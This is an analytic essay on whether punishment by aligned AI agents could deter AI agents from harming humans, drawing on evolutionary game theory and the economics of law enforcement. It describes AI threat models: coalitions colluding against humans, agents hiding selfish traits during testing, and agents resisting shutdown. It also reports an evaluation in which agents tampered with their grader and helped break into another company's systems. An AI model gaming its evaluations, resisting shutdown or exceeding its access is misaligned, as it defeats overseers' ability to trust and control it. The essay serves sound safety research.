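# Punishment-Sustained Norms and the Enforcement Power Needed to Protect Humans from AI Agents

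## The question and the quantities that decide it

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a population follow and expect others to follow. Human groups sustain many of their norms by punishing people who break them. For example, a person who cheats loses customers, standing or a place in the group. AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Once large numbers of them deal with one another, they could develop their own norms, and punishment could sustain those too. The norm that would matter most to people is one against harming humans.

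Models and experiments show that punishment can sustain almost any norm, including norms that leave those who follow them worse off. So a norm against harming people can hold even if an agent could profit from breaking it. The question is how much monitoring, detection and sanctioning power the agents that keep the norm need to ensure that no agent gains by breaking it.

### The selection argument and the AI Leviathan

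The question grew out of a worry about competition. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection among competing AIs will favour those that disregard human interests. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: the members of a population vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet these conditions without DNA, and they do, because companies adapt them to different purposes, developers build each version from the last, and users adopt some versions more than others.

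Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that is generous to other AIs and indifferent to people therefore counts as selfish. He compares an agent that will never break the law with one that breaks it when it can escape notice, or will "risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits". The less scrupulous agent has every option that the law-abiding one has, plus illegal ones. It may seldom use these, but whenever breaking the law is profitable, the agent and the company that runs it do better. Rivals copy what works, so selection favours the less scrupulous agent. Since many generations of AIs could fit into minutes, small advantages could add up quickly.

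Hendrycks expects the usual sources of human cooperation to fail to protect humans from AIs. Reciprocity needs partners with something to offer, and a far more capable AI would have little to gain from people. Kin selection favours relatives, and AIs resemble one another much more than they resemble humans. Competition between groups rewards groups that drop members who add nothing. Each of these could lead AIs to treat one another well while leaving people out, so a norm protecting humans would need some other support.

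Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan" as support, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective that holds a monopoly on legitimate force. Many AIs would delegate power to the collective in exchange for protection and order, and the collective would restrain defectors. The precedent is what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which weaker members of a human group band together against a would-be tyrant. Weapons help them because a weak person with a weapon can beat a strong one. Hendrycks thinks such a coalition may be the best defence against individual selfish AIs. He also wants developers to build its infrastructure early, citing the internet, whose designers did not have security in mind and left others to patch it for decades.

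Hendrycks concedes that a Leviathan works only while no single agent is stronger than all the rest combined, and that power often concentrates at the top. He also concedes that destroying a robust AI may be hard even for a large coalition. Worst, the cooperating AIs could collude against humans, in which case helping them organise would have been catastrophic. His answer is to keep the coalition dependent on people, somewhat as corals and the algae living inside them depend on each other, though he admits that selection would push against this, since AIs could do most things more efficiently without us.

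We can't tell from a coalition's enforcement power whether its members will collude against humans. A coalition strong enough to shut out any defector may well be strong enough to shut out humans too, so its members' alignment has to be secured by other means. Hendrycks comes closest to saying how much power is enough with the condition that no agent be stronger than the rest combined. That condition concerns only whether the coalition would win a fight with a defector, and even a coalition with overwhelming strength can fail to notice that one of its members is stealing from people.

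### The objections

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments where evolutionary biology and economics could have supplied a model. He said any such model should include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, as they were then doing by preferring GPT-4 to its predecessor. Second, people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's reward to how well the work serves the person who ordered it. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them. Formal models have since appeared, with mixed results. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), simple altruism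 soon gives way to selfish mutants.

A fuller version of Cowen's point about pleasing people is that people breed AIs much as they breed domestic animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders produced meek, obedient dogs by not letting dogs that attacked people reproduce. Dogs differ from wolves in this respect because people control their reproduction. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, whereas breeders get the traits they select for, and Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of conflating the two. They add that commercial competition need not erode safety either, since airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer, thanks to regulation and to passengers who care about crashes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further,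 arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive or sycophantic rather than dominant.

Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in an appendix. He wrote that breeders under competitive pressure mostly select for traits that keep them competitive, and that an agent that hides its selfish traits during testing will pass the test. Boudry and Friederich find the second point nearly circular, since an agent must already be selfish to have selfishness to hide. That seems right as a criticism of the evolutionary story, but it matters less for enforcement, because would-be punishers face the same problem whether selection, a flaw in training or a malicious user produced the first agent willing to harm people.

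Both camps agree that AIs could become dangerous if the breeders lose control. Boudry and Friederich say that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources, could gravely endanger human societies. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports a similar distinction by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They contrast breeder scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in open environments outside human control. Boudry thinks they overstate how close the ecosystem scenarios are. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the precautionary principle, which says that where the damage could be irreversible, a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective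 measures.

The breeding reply leaves a gap for a norm protecting humans, because breeding serves the breeder and can harm other people. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention fighting dogs, which people have bred to be vicious towards strangers, and warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Similarly, an agent can please the company that runs it by cheating people who are not its customers. So the norm may need enforcing in a breeder scenario too, although there regulators and courts can do some of the enforcing and people can stop running the offending agent. In an ecosystem scenario, the agents that keep the norm would have to do far more of the enforcing themselves.

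### Terms and the deterrence condition

*Defection against humans* occurs when an agent seeks its own gain by breaking the norm that protects humans. An *aligned agent* keeps the norm and is willing to sanction agents that break it. It becomes an *enforcer* when it acts to detect or sanction defection. A *sanction* is any penalty enforcers impose for defecting. In a *boycott*, enforcers compete with the defector for resources or refuse to deal with it. A *replication penalty* reduces the number of copies or successors of the defector that are run. *Sanctioning capacity* is how much monitoring, attribution and punishing enforcers can carry out in a given period.

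Four quantities then decide whether defection pays. The right-hand column gives their values in an example with invented units.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (*g*) | What an agent obtains by defecting, beyond what it would have had by complying | 40 |
| Loss (*L*) | How much the sanctioned agent loses by the sanction | 100 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | The probability that enforcers notice a defection and attribute it to the right agent in time to sanction it | must exceed 0.40 |
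| False-punishment rate (*f*) | The probability that enforcers sanction a compliant agent, by mistake or on a false accusation | 0 for now |

Suppose that an agent is deciding whether to defect. If it does, it gains *g* for certain and loses *L* with probability *d*, so on average its position changes by *g* − *dL*. Defection does not pay when this is negative:

*d* × *L* > *g*, or equivalently *d* > *g* / *L*.

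This is the deterrence condition in its simplest case. Hendrycks's agent that compares fines with profits is making roughly this calculation, except that it must also include the chance of escaping the fine. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no amount of monitoring will deter a defector that would lose no more from the sanction than it gains by defecting.

The simple form of the condition makes four assumptions. The defector keeps its gain even when caught. It is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average outcome. Enforcers never punish the innocent, which would make complying less worthwhile and so weaken deterrence. Finally, aligned agents are willing to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off.

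In a hypothetical population of 10,000 agents, one handles payments and could gain 40 units by draining the savings of the people it works for. The sanction is full exclusion, in which every other agent boycotts the defector and the defector loses 100 units. To deter the theft, the detection rate *d* must exceed 40/100, or 0.40. If enforcers catch 30% of such thefts, the agent expects to gain 10 units (40 − 30) and the norm fails. If they catch half, it expects to lose 10. A theft counts toward *d* only if it leads to the sanction. If enforcers notice 80% of thefts but trace only half of those to the right agent in time, *d* is exactly 0.40, which is too low because the agent still breaks even.

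### Two senses of "unprofitable"

So far, "defection does not pay" has meant that a reasoning agent expects to lose by defecting and so holds back. It can also mean that defecting types leave fewer copies than complying types and so become rarer, whether or not any agent reasons. The inequality has the same form in both cases, but its inputs differ. A reasoning agent's choice depends on the detection rate it believes in and the losses it cares about, while selection depends on the actual detection rate and the losses that reduce copying.

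Punishment can work through an agent's foresight or through selection, and either can fail without the other. If a company goes on copying an agent through a boycott, the boycott has no effect on selection, even if the agent would much rather have avoided it. An agent that wrongly believes no one is watching will defect however good the monitoring is. Its type may then die out, but only after it has harmed people, and that harm may be large or permanent. Unlike foresight, selection cannot prevent a first offence and can only make later ones rarer.

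Punishment can also deter a behaviour without removing the disposition behind it. Drawing on Boehm, Hendrycks notes that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, sometimes severely, yet both persist. He attributes this to "smart restraint", in which individuals behave selfishly only where they would not be punished for it, and so still pass the disposition to their descendants.

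Suppose enforcers in the example detect every defection in half of all situations and none in the other half. The average detection rate is 0.50, above the 0.40 threshold, and an agent that defects everywhere loses 10 units per opportunity. But an agent that can tell when enforcers are watching complies in those situations and defects in the rest, where it gains 40 units each time. It averages 20 units per opportunity more than a compliant agent does. If higher payoffs lead to more copies, its type spreads. To deter such agents, the detection rate has to exceed 0.40 in every kind of situation they can tell apart, not just on average.

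## Why punishment can hold almost any norm in place

The deterrence condition applies to an agent that already lives among punishers. It does not explain why a population of punishers would last or which norms they could uphold. Biologists and game theorists have studied both questions for human groups.

### Boyd and Richerson's model

In early models of cooperation, individuals responded to a cheat by ceasing to cooperate. In a large group, this also hurts everyone who behaved well, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) note in *Why People Punish Defectors* that this kind of cooperation rarely survives in groups of more than about ten. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) instead let members punish the cheat directly.

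In their model, groups of *n* individuals form at random from a large population. Each member first chooses whether to perform an act such as contributing to a common project. The act lowers the member's payoff by *c* and produces a total benefit *b*, which the group shares equally. Members then choose whether to punish. Each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by *k* and the target's by *h*. A member who intends to perform the act fails by mistake with a small probability *e*. The group may then stay together for further rounds, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

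The strategies differ in whether members perform the act and whom they punish. Defectors never perform the act, while reluctant cooperators perform it only after someone has punished them. Some cooperators perform the act but don't punish anyone. Punishers perform it and punish those who don't. Moralists do both and also punish members who fail to punish.

Henrich and Boyd later wrote out the payoffs for a version with the same parts, in which the costly act comes once and a fixed number of punishment stages follow. Suppose that a share *m* of the members punish defectors. Since punishers also slip with probability *e*, a defector loses *P* = *n* × *m* × (1 − *e*) × *h*. A member that means to comply pays *c* with probability 1 − *e*, and with probability *e* it slips and loses *P*. Both receive the same share of whatever the group has produced, so this share cancels out of the comparison.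 The complying member comes out ahead by

(1 − *e*) × (*P* − *c*),

which is positive whenever *n* × *m* × (1 − *e*) × *h* > *c*.

When a punishing strategy is common, it resists defectors if being punished leaves them worse off than complying would. This condition does not depend on the benefit *b*, so it can hold whether the act helps the group, does nothing or does damage.

This is the deterrence condition written in different symbols, with a detection rate of 1 because Henrich and Boyd assume that every member sees every defection. In the example of the 10,000 agents, *c* is the 40 units an agent gives up by leaving people's savings alone. *P* is the 100 units it loses through full exclusion, or about 0.01 units for each agent that refuses to deal with it.

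The formula leaves out one small term. A member gets back *b*/*n* from its own act, so the true cost of complying is *c* − *b*/*n*. A harmful act has a negative *b* and so costs more to perform, but the difference is tiny in a large group. If an act costs an agent 40 units and destroys 1,000 units of wealth in a population of 10,000 agents, each agent bears 0.1 units of the damage. Punishment has to exceed 40.1 units instead of 40.

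The argument so far assumes that some members punish. When nearly everyone complies, a member that never punishes saves about *n* × *e* × *k*, the cost of punishing other members' slips, so it does a little better than the punishers and its strategy spreads. Punishing the non-punishers can stop this. If a share *m*₂ of the members do so, punishing is worthwhile under Henrich and Boyd's payoffs when *m*₂ × (1 − *e*) × *h* > *e* × *k*. This condition does not depend on the benefit or cost of the act.

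But those who punish non-punishers also lose something by doing so, and someone would have to punish those who shirk this duty. Boyd and Richerson's moralists end this regress by punishing failures to punish at every level. Henrich and Boyd accept that the solution is cogent but say it "seems like a mathematical trick". They prefer to rely on a slight tendency to copy what most others do rather than what benefits individuals most. The weight given to copying the majority must be at least roughly *e* × *k*/*h*, where *e* is how often members slip, *k* is what the punisher loses, and *h* is what the punished member loses. If members slip 1% of the time and the punisher loses a third as much as the punished member, a weight of about 0.3% is enough to keep punishment common. Without punishment, the weight would have to exceed 50%. Copying the majority is no more selective than punishment, since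 it preserves whatever the majority does.

The benefit of the act does affect how punishment gets started. Boyd and Richerson found that if one individual gains more from the others' compliance than it loses by making them comply, punishers can increase from low numbers, though only to a modest share of the population. This does little to help a norm that protects humans, because the benefit goes to people. An agent that punishes a thief gains from the punishment only if it has some stake in the victim's welfare. Aligned agents are assumed either to have such a stake or to be willing to punish without one.

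### The folk theorem and the minmax payoff

Game theorists reached a similar result for players who reason about their own interests. They call it the folk theorem because it circulated before anyone published it. It concerns repeated games, in which the same players face the same choices every round and can respond to what the others did before. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

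The theorem depends on each player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can. For example, if an agent can still earn 2 units a round by itself when all the others refuse to deal with it, its minmax payoff is 2. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Any set of average payoffs that the players could achieve together, and that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff, can be the result of an equilibrium of the repeated game if the players care enough about the future.

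In the simplest proof, everyone follows the agreed pattern until a player departs from it, and the others then hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. A patient player would lose more from this than it could gain by departing. But the others may not want to carry out the punishment, since it can hurt them as much as it hurts the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the players hold the offender down only long enough to wipe out its gain, then move to a pattern that gives the punishers a small bonus. If a player shirks its part in the punishment, the others punish it next.

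Whether exclusion deters the theft in the example depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the theft gains the agent 40 units, and it earns 10 units a round from dealing with others, all of which it loses when they exclude it. If it values each round at about 0.91 times the round before, it loses 100 units from permanent exclusion starting the next round. If it values each round at 0.75 times the one before, it loses only 30, so it gains more than it loses even if enforcers are sure to catch it. The break-even value is 0.8. Exclusion need not be permanent to deter a very patient agent, because it loses nearly 50 units in five rounds.

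With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem also requires the players' interests to differ enough for the group to reward one without rewarding all. In their example, three players always receive identical payoffs. Two of them can hold the third to zero, but only by getting zero themselves, and no equilibrium of the repeated game pushes the average payoff below one quarter. Copies of one AI system that all cared about the same total would be in this position, because fining any one of them would penalize them all.

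The theorem also covers players who punish for reasons other than profit. If a game has a known last round, nobody has a reason to punish in that round, and threats in earlier rounds can then fail for the same reason. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can be prevented by a small probability that a player is "crazy", meaning committed to some rule of conduct regardless of payoff. They prove for two players that almost any outcome can again be obtained by choosing the crazy players' rule. Aligned agents resemble these committed players. Their commitment can make a threat credible, and the rule they are committed to determines which norm the threat supports.

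For people, the minmax payoff is what they could secure if every agent acted against them. It depends on what they can protect or withhold, such as savings out of the agents' reach or a power supply they can cut. Suppose people in the example receive 60 units a round from the agents' work but could secure only 5 if all the agents opposed them. The folk theorem then allows a stable arrangement in which people receive 60, but also one in which they receive 6, provided the agents stay above their own minmax payoffs.

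People who can punish agents can help hold them to the better arrangement. If people have little power to punish, other agents have to do the punishing, and those agents could just as well hold one another to the worse arrangement. Raising people's minmax payoff would rule out the worst arrangements, whatever norm the agents enforce. If agents controlled so much that people had no moves left, people would no longer be players in the game and would not have even this minimum.

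### Large populations of strangers

In the games above, the same players keep meeting, but agents in a large population mostly deal with strangers, so a cheated partner may never get the chance to retaliate. If the 10,000 agents pair off at random each round, two given agents meet about once in 10,000 rounds. A defector would then lose about 0.01 units in all from a boycott by one partner, compared with 100 from a boycott by everyone.

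Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended the theory to populations whose members change partners, and found two ways to sustain cooperation. In one, members know only what has happened to them. An agent cheated by a partner stops cooperating with its later partners, they do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the original cheater. Game theorists call these contagion strategies. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe them as a way for large groups with limited information to support cooperation. The breakdown also hurts many agents that did nothing wrong.

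Contagion is also poorly suited to protecting humans. It starts when a cheated agent changes how it treats other agents. When the victim of a theft is a person, contagion starts only if an agent learns of the theft and responds.

Kandori's other method gives each member a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and updates it according to how the member behaves. A partner who has never met the member can read the label and refuse to deal with them. Kandori proved a folk theorem showing that a community with such labels can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome.

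This replaces a lot of memory with one shared record, which full exclusion in the example requires. The 9,999 agents that did not witness the theft need only learn that the thief has lost its good standing, though somebody still has to discover the theft and change the right label. "Mutually beneficial" refers to the members who deal with one another. A label can record whether an agent has robbed people or whether it has helped other agents rob them.

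### A harmful norm in the laboratory

These results show what could be stable, but evolved human psychology might still keep people from enforcing useless norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 232 students in 58 groups of four.

The experiment used a variant of the standard public goods game, in which players contribute to a common account and the experimenter multiplies the contributions and shares them out. Normally the group does best if everyone contributes. In this variant, each unit a player contributed returned either 0.25 or 0.20 units to each of the four members, so the group broke even at the higher rate and lost a fifth of every contribution at the lower rate. At both rates, the contributor lost money and the other three members gained.

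In each of the game's 20 rounds, players received 30 units and could contribute up to 20. In half the groups, they could then spend 1 unit to take 3 from another player. Abbink and colleagues reassigned the players' identifiers every round so nobody could easily retaliate for an earlier punishment.

| Return per unit to each member | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
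|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no gain to the group) | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 (a loss to the group) | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Of the 116 players who could punish, 83 did so at least once. Players who contributed less than their co-players' average received about 1.2 penalty points a round and lost about 3.6 units as a result. A player gains roughly that much by holding back four or five units, so the punishment was large enough to make moderate contributions worthwhile.

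In the destructive version, punishment led players to contribute more, which cost each of them 10.8 units over the 20 rounds, before counting the cost of giving and receiving punishment. This loss was under 2% of the 600 units each player received, and average contributions stayed far below the maximum of 20.

A second experiment, with 115 participants, tested whether a norm lay behind this behaviour. Participants read the instructions for the destructive game and rated how appropriate each contribution would be. They earned 10 Australian dollars if they matched the most common answer, which rewarded them for reporting what others would approve of. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was best for the group. Ratings leaned the same way whether or not the instructions allowed punishment, which suggests that players already held a norm of fairness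 or generosity and that punishment enforced it. Among participants shown the history of a game with punishment, those who saw more punishment condemned zero contributions more strongly.

Abbink and colleagues cannot say exactly what the norm was, or rule out that some players acted on personal moral commitments. Their 20 rounds are also too few to show how long a harmful norm would last. Rewards can support such a norm too. In a similar game in Kamijo, Kira and Nitta's *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (2020), wasteful contributions rose when some participants could reward one another. The experiments show that real people will spend money to enforce a norm that leaves their group poorer. They are weaker evidence than the models that punishment can sustain any norm, because contributing at least looks generous.

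### What the results assume about capacity

The models let punishers do several things that enforcers among AI agents would have to be able to do in practice.

1. Enforcers are already common. Boyd and Richerson's moralists hold a norm in place once most of the population consists of them. When punishers are rare and punish regardless of support, they bear heavy costs and die out, as Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, modelled groups that ostracise shirkers. Selfish members stop shirking only when the share of punishers passes a threshold, and an isolated group that starts below it ends up entirely selfish.

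2. Enforcers can tell who defected. Fudenberg and Maskin's players observe one another's past actions. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, relaxed this, so that players see only public outcomes that depend partly on chance. Their central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one must change the odds of the public outcomes differently from a deviation by the other. If two agents manage the same account and a theft by either leaves the same traces, seeing that the money has gone is not enough.

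3. The sanction costs a defector more than it gained. In Bowles and Gintis's model, the threshold share of punishers rises as ostracism becomes less costly to the shirker. If ostracism costs too little, even a group made up almost wholly of punishers cannot deter the rest. The folk theorem adds that the loss has to weigh enough with the player now, even when it falls in later rounds.

4. Errors are rare. Henrich and Boyd's comparison works best when the error rate is below 1/*n*, which they consider plausible unless groups are very large. For 10,000 agents this means fewer than one slip in 10,000. If agents slipped 1% of the time, about 100 would break the norm by accident in every round, and enforcers would have to sanction them all. The model does not include enforcers who punish agents that complied.

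These assumptions describe how much enforcers can see and do, not what the norm is for, so meeting them would strengthen a bad norm as readily as a good one.

### Rival norms

Suppose people offer an agent 40 units for reporting another agent's theft. The agents then adopt a norm against informing and exclude any informer, who loses 100 units as a result. Informing stops being profitable when the others' chance of identifying the informer exceeds 0.40, the same threshold as for theft. Punishment could therefore sustain a norm of silence as well as a norm of honesty. If silence prevailed, it would lower the detection rate for theft, and the norm protecting people depends on that rate.

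*Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* challenges the claim that punishment can stabilise anything. In its model, individuals can stay out of the common project, and punishment can enforce only strategies that improve payoffs, contrary to the "folk theorem" result for punishment. The objection is a good one where members can easily leave, because it is then hard to impose a ruinous norm on them.

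But a norm that makes agents better off may not protect people. The norm of silence could easily pass the test, since it lets agents steal with less risk. A norm protecting people limits what agents may take, and it passes only if agents that follow it still do better inside the arrangement than outside. They might, if trade with people is valuable enough and leaving means giving it up. So the option to leave can rule out some rival norms, but it can also threaten the norm that people want.

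Punishment can therefore keep a norm against harming humans stable even when every agent could profit from breaking it once. But these results give that norm no advantage over a rival norm if breaking either one brings the same gain and the same punishment. Which norm prevails has to depend on the enforcers, and in particular on which norm they are committed to when they become common.

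## Comparing the gain from defection with the sanction

Suppose enforcers committed to protecting humans have become common. To apply the deterrence condition, they have to estimate what an agent gains from each kind of harm and find a sanction that makes it lose more than it gains.

### Which acts count, and what an agent gains by them

Defection against humans includes theft, fraud, blackmail, sabotage, violence and seizing control of things people depend on, such as a power grid. It does not include mistakes. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that when AI agents do harm, it is often because they lack competence, whereas the law of agency developed around people with the wrong motives. A customer service agent that misstates a company's policy gains nothing by it, so no sanction will deter the error, but better training or testing might prevent it.

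Sometimes the gain goes to the company that runs the agent. If the company decides which agents to run and copy, *g* should also include its profit from cheating people. Sanctioning the company may then work better. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) find that many results about punishing an offender also apply to punishing the firm or contractor the offender works for.

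Enforcers should measure the gain in whatever the agent pursues, which may not be money. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of these agents helped break into the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They presumably stood to gain a better grade, which an estimate in money would have missed.

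The gain can also be far smaller than the harm. An agent that wipes a hospital's records to free some storage gains very little, so a light sanction would deter it if enforcers were likely to catch it. Enforcers should use the harm to judge how much effort the case deserves, but the *dL* needed to deter the agent depends on its gain.

The table applies the simple condition to three acts in the running example, where an excluded agent loses 100 units and enforcers never punish the innocent.

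| Act | Gain | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skimming a little from one payment | 0.4 | above 0.004 |
| Draining the savings of the people it works for | 40 | above 0.40 |
| Seizing a whole payment system | 5,000 | no rate is enough |

Skimming 100 times brings in as much as draining the savings once, but it gives enforcers 100 chances to notice. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offences as 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of detecting one offence. If enforcers have a 1% chance of detecting each theft, they catch an agent that plans 100 thefts about 63% of the time. On average, the agent commits about 63 thefts, collects 25 units and loses 63 units. Stigler adds that the authorities learn an offender's habits after each arrest, and concludes that criminals have a strong incentive to make rare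 attempts at very large sums.

His formula assumes that each theft carries an independent risk. If auditors ignore discrepancies below half a unit, an agent can steal 0.4 units a thousand times without being caught and end up with 400 units. Enforcers therefore need a way to add up small losses across accounts and over time.

As an agent's undiscovered thefts accumulate, it also has less to lose from another theft if enforcers can still trace the earlier ones. An agent that already expects exclusion with probability 0.9 has only 10 units left to lose, so even certain detection would not stop it from draining the savings for a gain of 40. Prompt or graded sanctions avoid this problem. Stigler gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. At a 1% detection rate, a loss of just over 40 units is enough to deter the skimming, so heavier penalties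 can be kept for larger thefts. Economists call this marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell warn that a steep enough scale may require penalties for lesser acts that are too light to deter them.

Sanctions cannot deter the 5,000-unit seizure, because the agent has only 100 units to lose. The seizure might also leave nobody able to punish the agent. But enforcers can limit how much an agent is able to seize. Stigler notes that owners of large fortunes do much of the guarding themselves, for example by placing funds with specialist custodians, so public punishments don't need to rise in proportion to the property. If no agent could move more than 40 units without approval from someone independent of it, enforcers would have to deter gains of at most 40 units.

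Enforcers can also punish an agent for preparing to defect. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after a spill. The fine for the tank can be smaller because the expected harm is smaller than the harm from an actual spill, which helps when the firm has limited assets. Suppose secretly gaining access to the payment system gives an agent a 0.5% chance of seizing the 5,000 units. That access is worth 25 units to the agent, so exclusion deters it if enforcers detect more than 25% of such break-ins.

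### Choosing a sanction the agent loses by

Enforcers could impose several kinds of sanction on a defector, and each has a way of costing it little.

| Sanction | What the agent loses | When it loses little |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money or computing credit | It has few assets, or its owner pays |
| Exclusion (a full boycott) | Income and help from other agents | It can work alone or find partners outside the boycott |
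| Loss of reputation | Partners who check its record | It can return under a new name |
| Shutdown | Everything one running copy would have done | Other copies carry on |
| Replication penalty | Copies or successors | It can copy itself by other routes |

These sanctions also differ in how much they cost everyone else. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), measures this with a coefficient *b*, the cost of a punishment to society divided by its cost to the offender. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because others receive what the offender pays. For imprisonment it is above 1, because others also pay for the guards and buildings. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a court should use imprisonment only after fines have exhausted the offender's wealth. Among AI agents, it also makes sense to use fines before exclusion, because enforcers that exclude a defector give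 up whatever they would have earned by dealing with it.

A fine can also take back what the agent stole, which the simple condition leaves out. If a caught thief in the example returns the 40 units and also loses 100, the detection rate only has to exceed 40/140, or about 0.29. Recovery works only if the money is still within reach, so it does little against an agent that has already spent it on computing.

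Loss of reputation deters an agent only if other agents act on it, so it works mainly by leading them to exclude the offender. Shutdown also works when the threat fails to deter, because the copy can't offend again. But Kolt notes that shutting down an agent may be disruptive if people rely on it for something important, and difficult if it can resist.

All this assumes that the loss would deter the agent, and Kolt doubts that it will. He quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their designers programmed them to maximise. Fear of bankruptcy, prison or disgrace restrains many people, but an agent trained to complete tasks may have no reason to avoid any of them.

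Designers might be able to give agents such concerns, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that values its own money has a conflict of interest with the people whose money it manages. An agent that values its own freedom has a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm.

The objection holds for money and freedom as ends in themselves. But an agent that values neither can still lose from exclusion if losing its accounts, tools and partners sets back its task. *L* is then the progress it loses. This is only a partial answer, because an agent that wants to finish its task also has a reason to resist shutdown. Designers can't easily avoid motives like this that come with having a goal, even if they avoid adding new ones.

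Sanctions that work through selection avoid the objection because they make defecting agents rarer whether or not any agent minds the loss. The gain from defection and the loss from the sanction are then both measured in numbers of copies. An agent's indifference to money no longer matters, as long as the copies are paid for with money.

For this to work, the penalty has to target whatever passes the behaviour on. Shutting down one of 1,000 identical copies removes 0.1% of them and doesn't change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Enforcers would have to restrict the whole model version or the training recipe behind it, which is a much heavier step and penalises every user of the model.

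### Trading probability against severity

Becker treats an offender as someone who compares prospects. In the symbols used here, an agent that steals can expect

*d* × *U*(*g* − *L*) + (1 − *d*) × *U*(*g*),

where *U* is the value it places on ending up with a given number of units. For a risk-neutral agent this is the familiar *g* − *dL*, so only the product of *d* and *L* matters. A 40% chance of losing 100 units, a 10% chance of losing 400 and a 1% chance of losing 4,000 all have the same expected cost.

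Detection takes investigators and equipment, but a larger penalty may cost little more to impose than a smaller one. Becker finds that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to let the probability of conviction fall towards zero and make the punishment correspondingly severe. He suggests that this saving helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them harshly.

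The result depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Raising the penalty by 10% deters a risk-averse offender more than raising the probability of punishment by 10%, while the opposite is true for an offender who likes risk. Judges commonly say that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. Becker shows that if they are right, offenders like risk, and he cites estimates for seven felonies across American states that support the same conclusion.

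Competition could put AI agents in the same position. Suppose a company will replace an agent unless it finishes the month 30 units ahead, and the agent has no honest way to do so. If replacement is the worst that can happen to it, a heavier penalty will not deter it, and it will steal whenever it has some chance of escaping detection. Only a higher detection rate can reduce its chance of success, and detection must be nearly certain before stealing becomes pointless.

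Even with a risk-neutral agent, enforcers can't raise *L* without limit. If exclusion already takes everything the agent has, they can't make up for poor detection by announcing a loss of 400. Each extension of a sanction also deters less than the last. Polinsky and Shavell note that criminals may heavily discount the later years of a prison sentence, and an impatient agent would discount the later rounds of exclusion in the same way.

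Becker minimises the total cost of offences, enforcement and punishment, so his best policy tolerates some offences. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that the best detection rate leaves the expected fine below the harm, because this saves on enforcement. A detection rate that is "optimal" in this literature is therefore probably too low for a norm that no agent should gain by breaking.

### The condition when enforcers make mistakes

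So far enforcers have punished only the guilty. If they also sanction a compliant agent with probability *f*, complying no longer leaves it where it was. It expects to lose *fL*. An agent that defects expects *g* − *dL*, as before. Defection does not pay when

*g* − *dL* < −*fL*, which is the same as (*d* − *f*) × *L* > *g*.

Dividing by *L* gives *d* > *g*/*L* + *f*. With *f* at 0.05, the detection rate in the example has to exceed 0.40 + 0.05, or 0.45. Here *d* is the total probability that a defector is sanctioned, for any reason. If a thief who escapes detection still runs the ordinary 5% risk of a false accusation, the required rate of correct detection is only about 0.42. But a clever thief may well be better than its neighbours at avoiding suspicion, so 0.45 is the safer figure to plan with.

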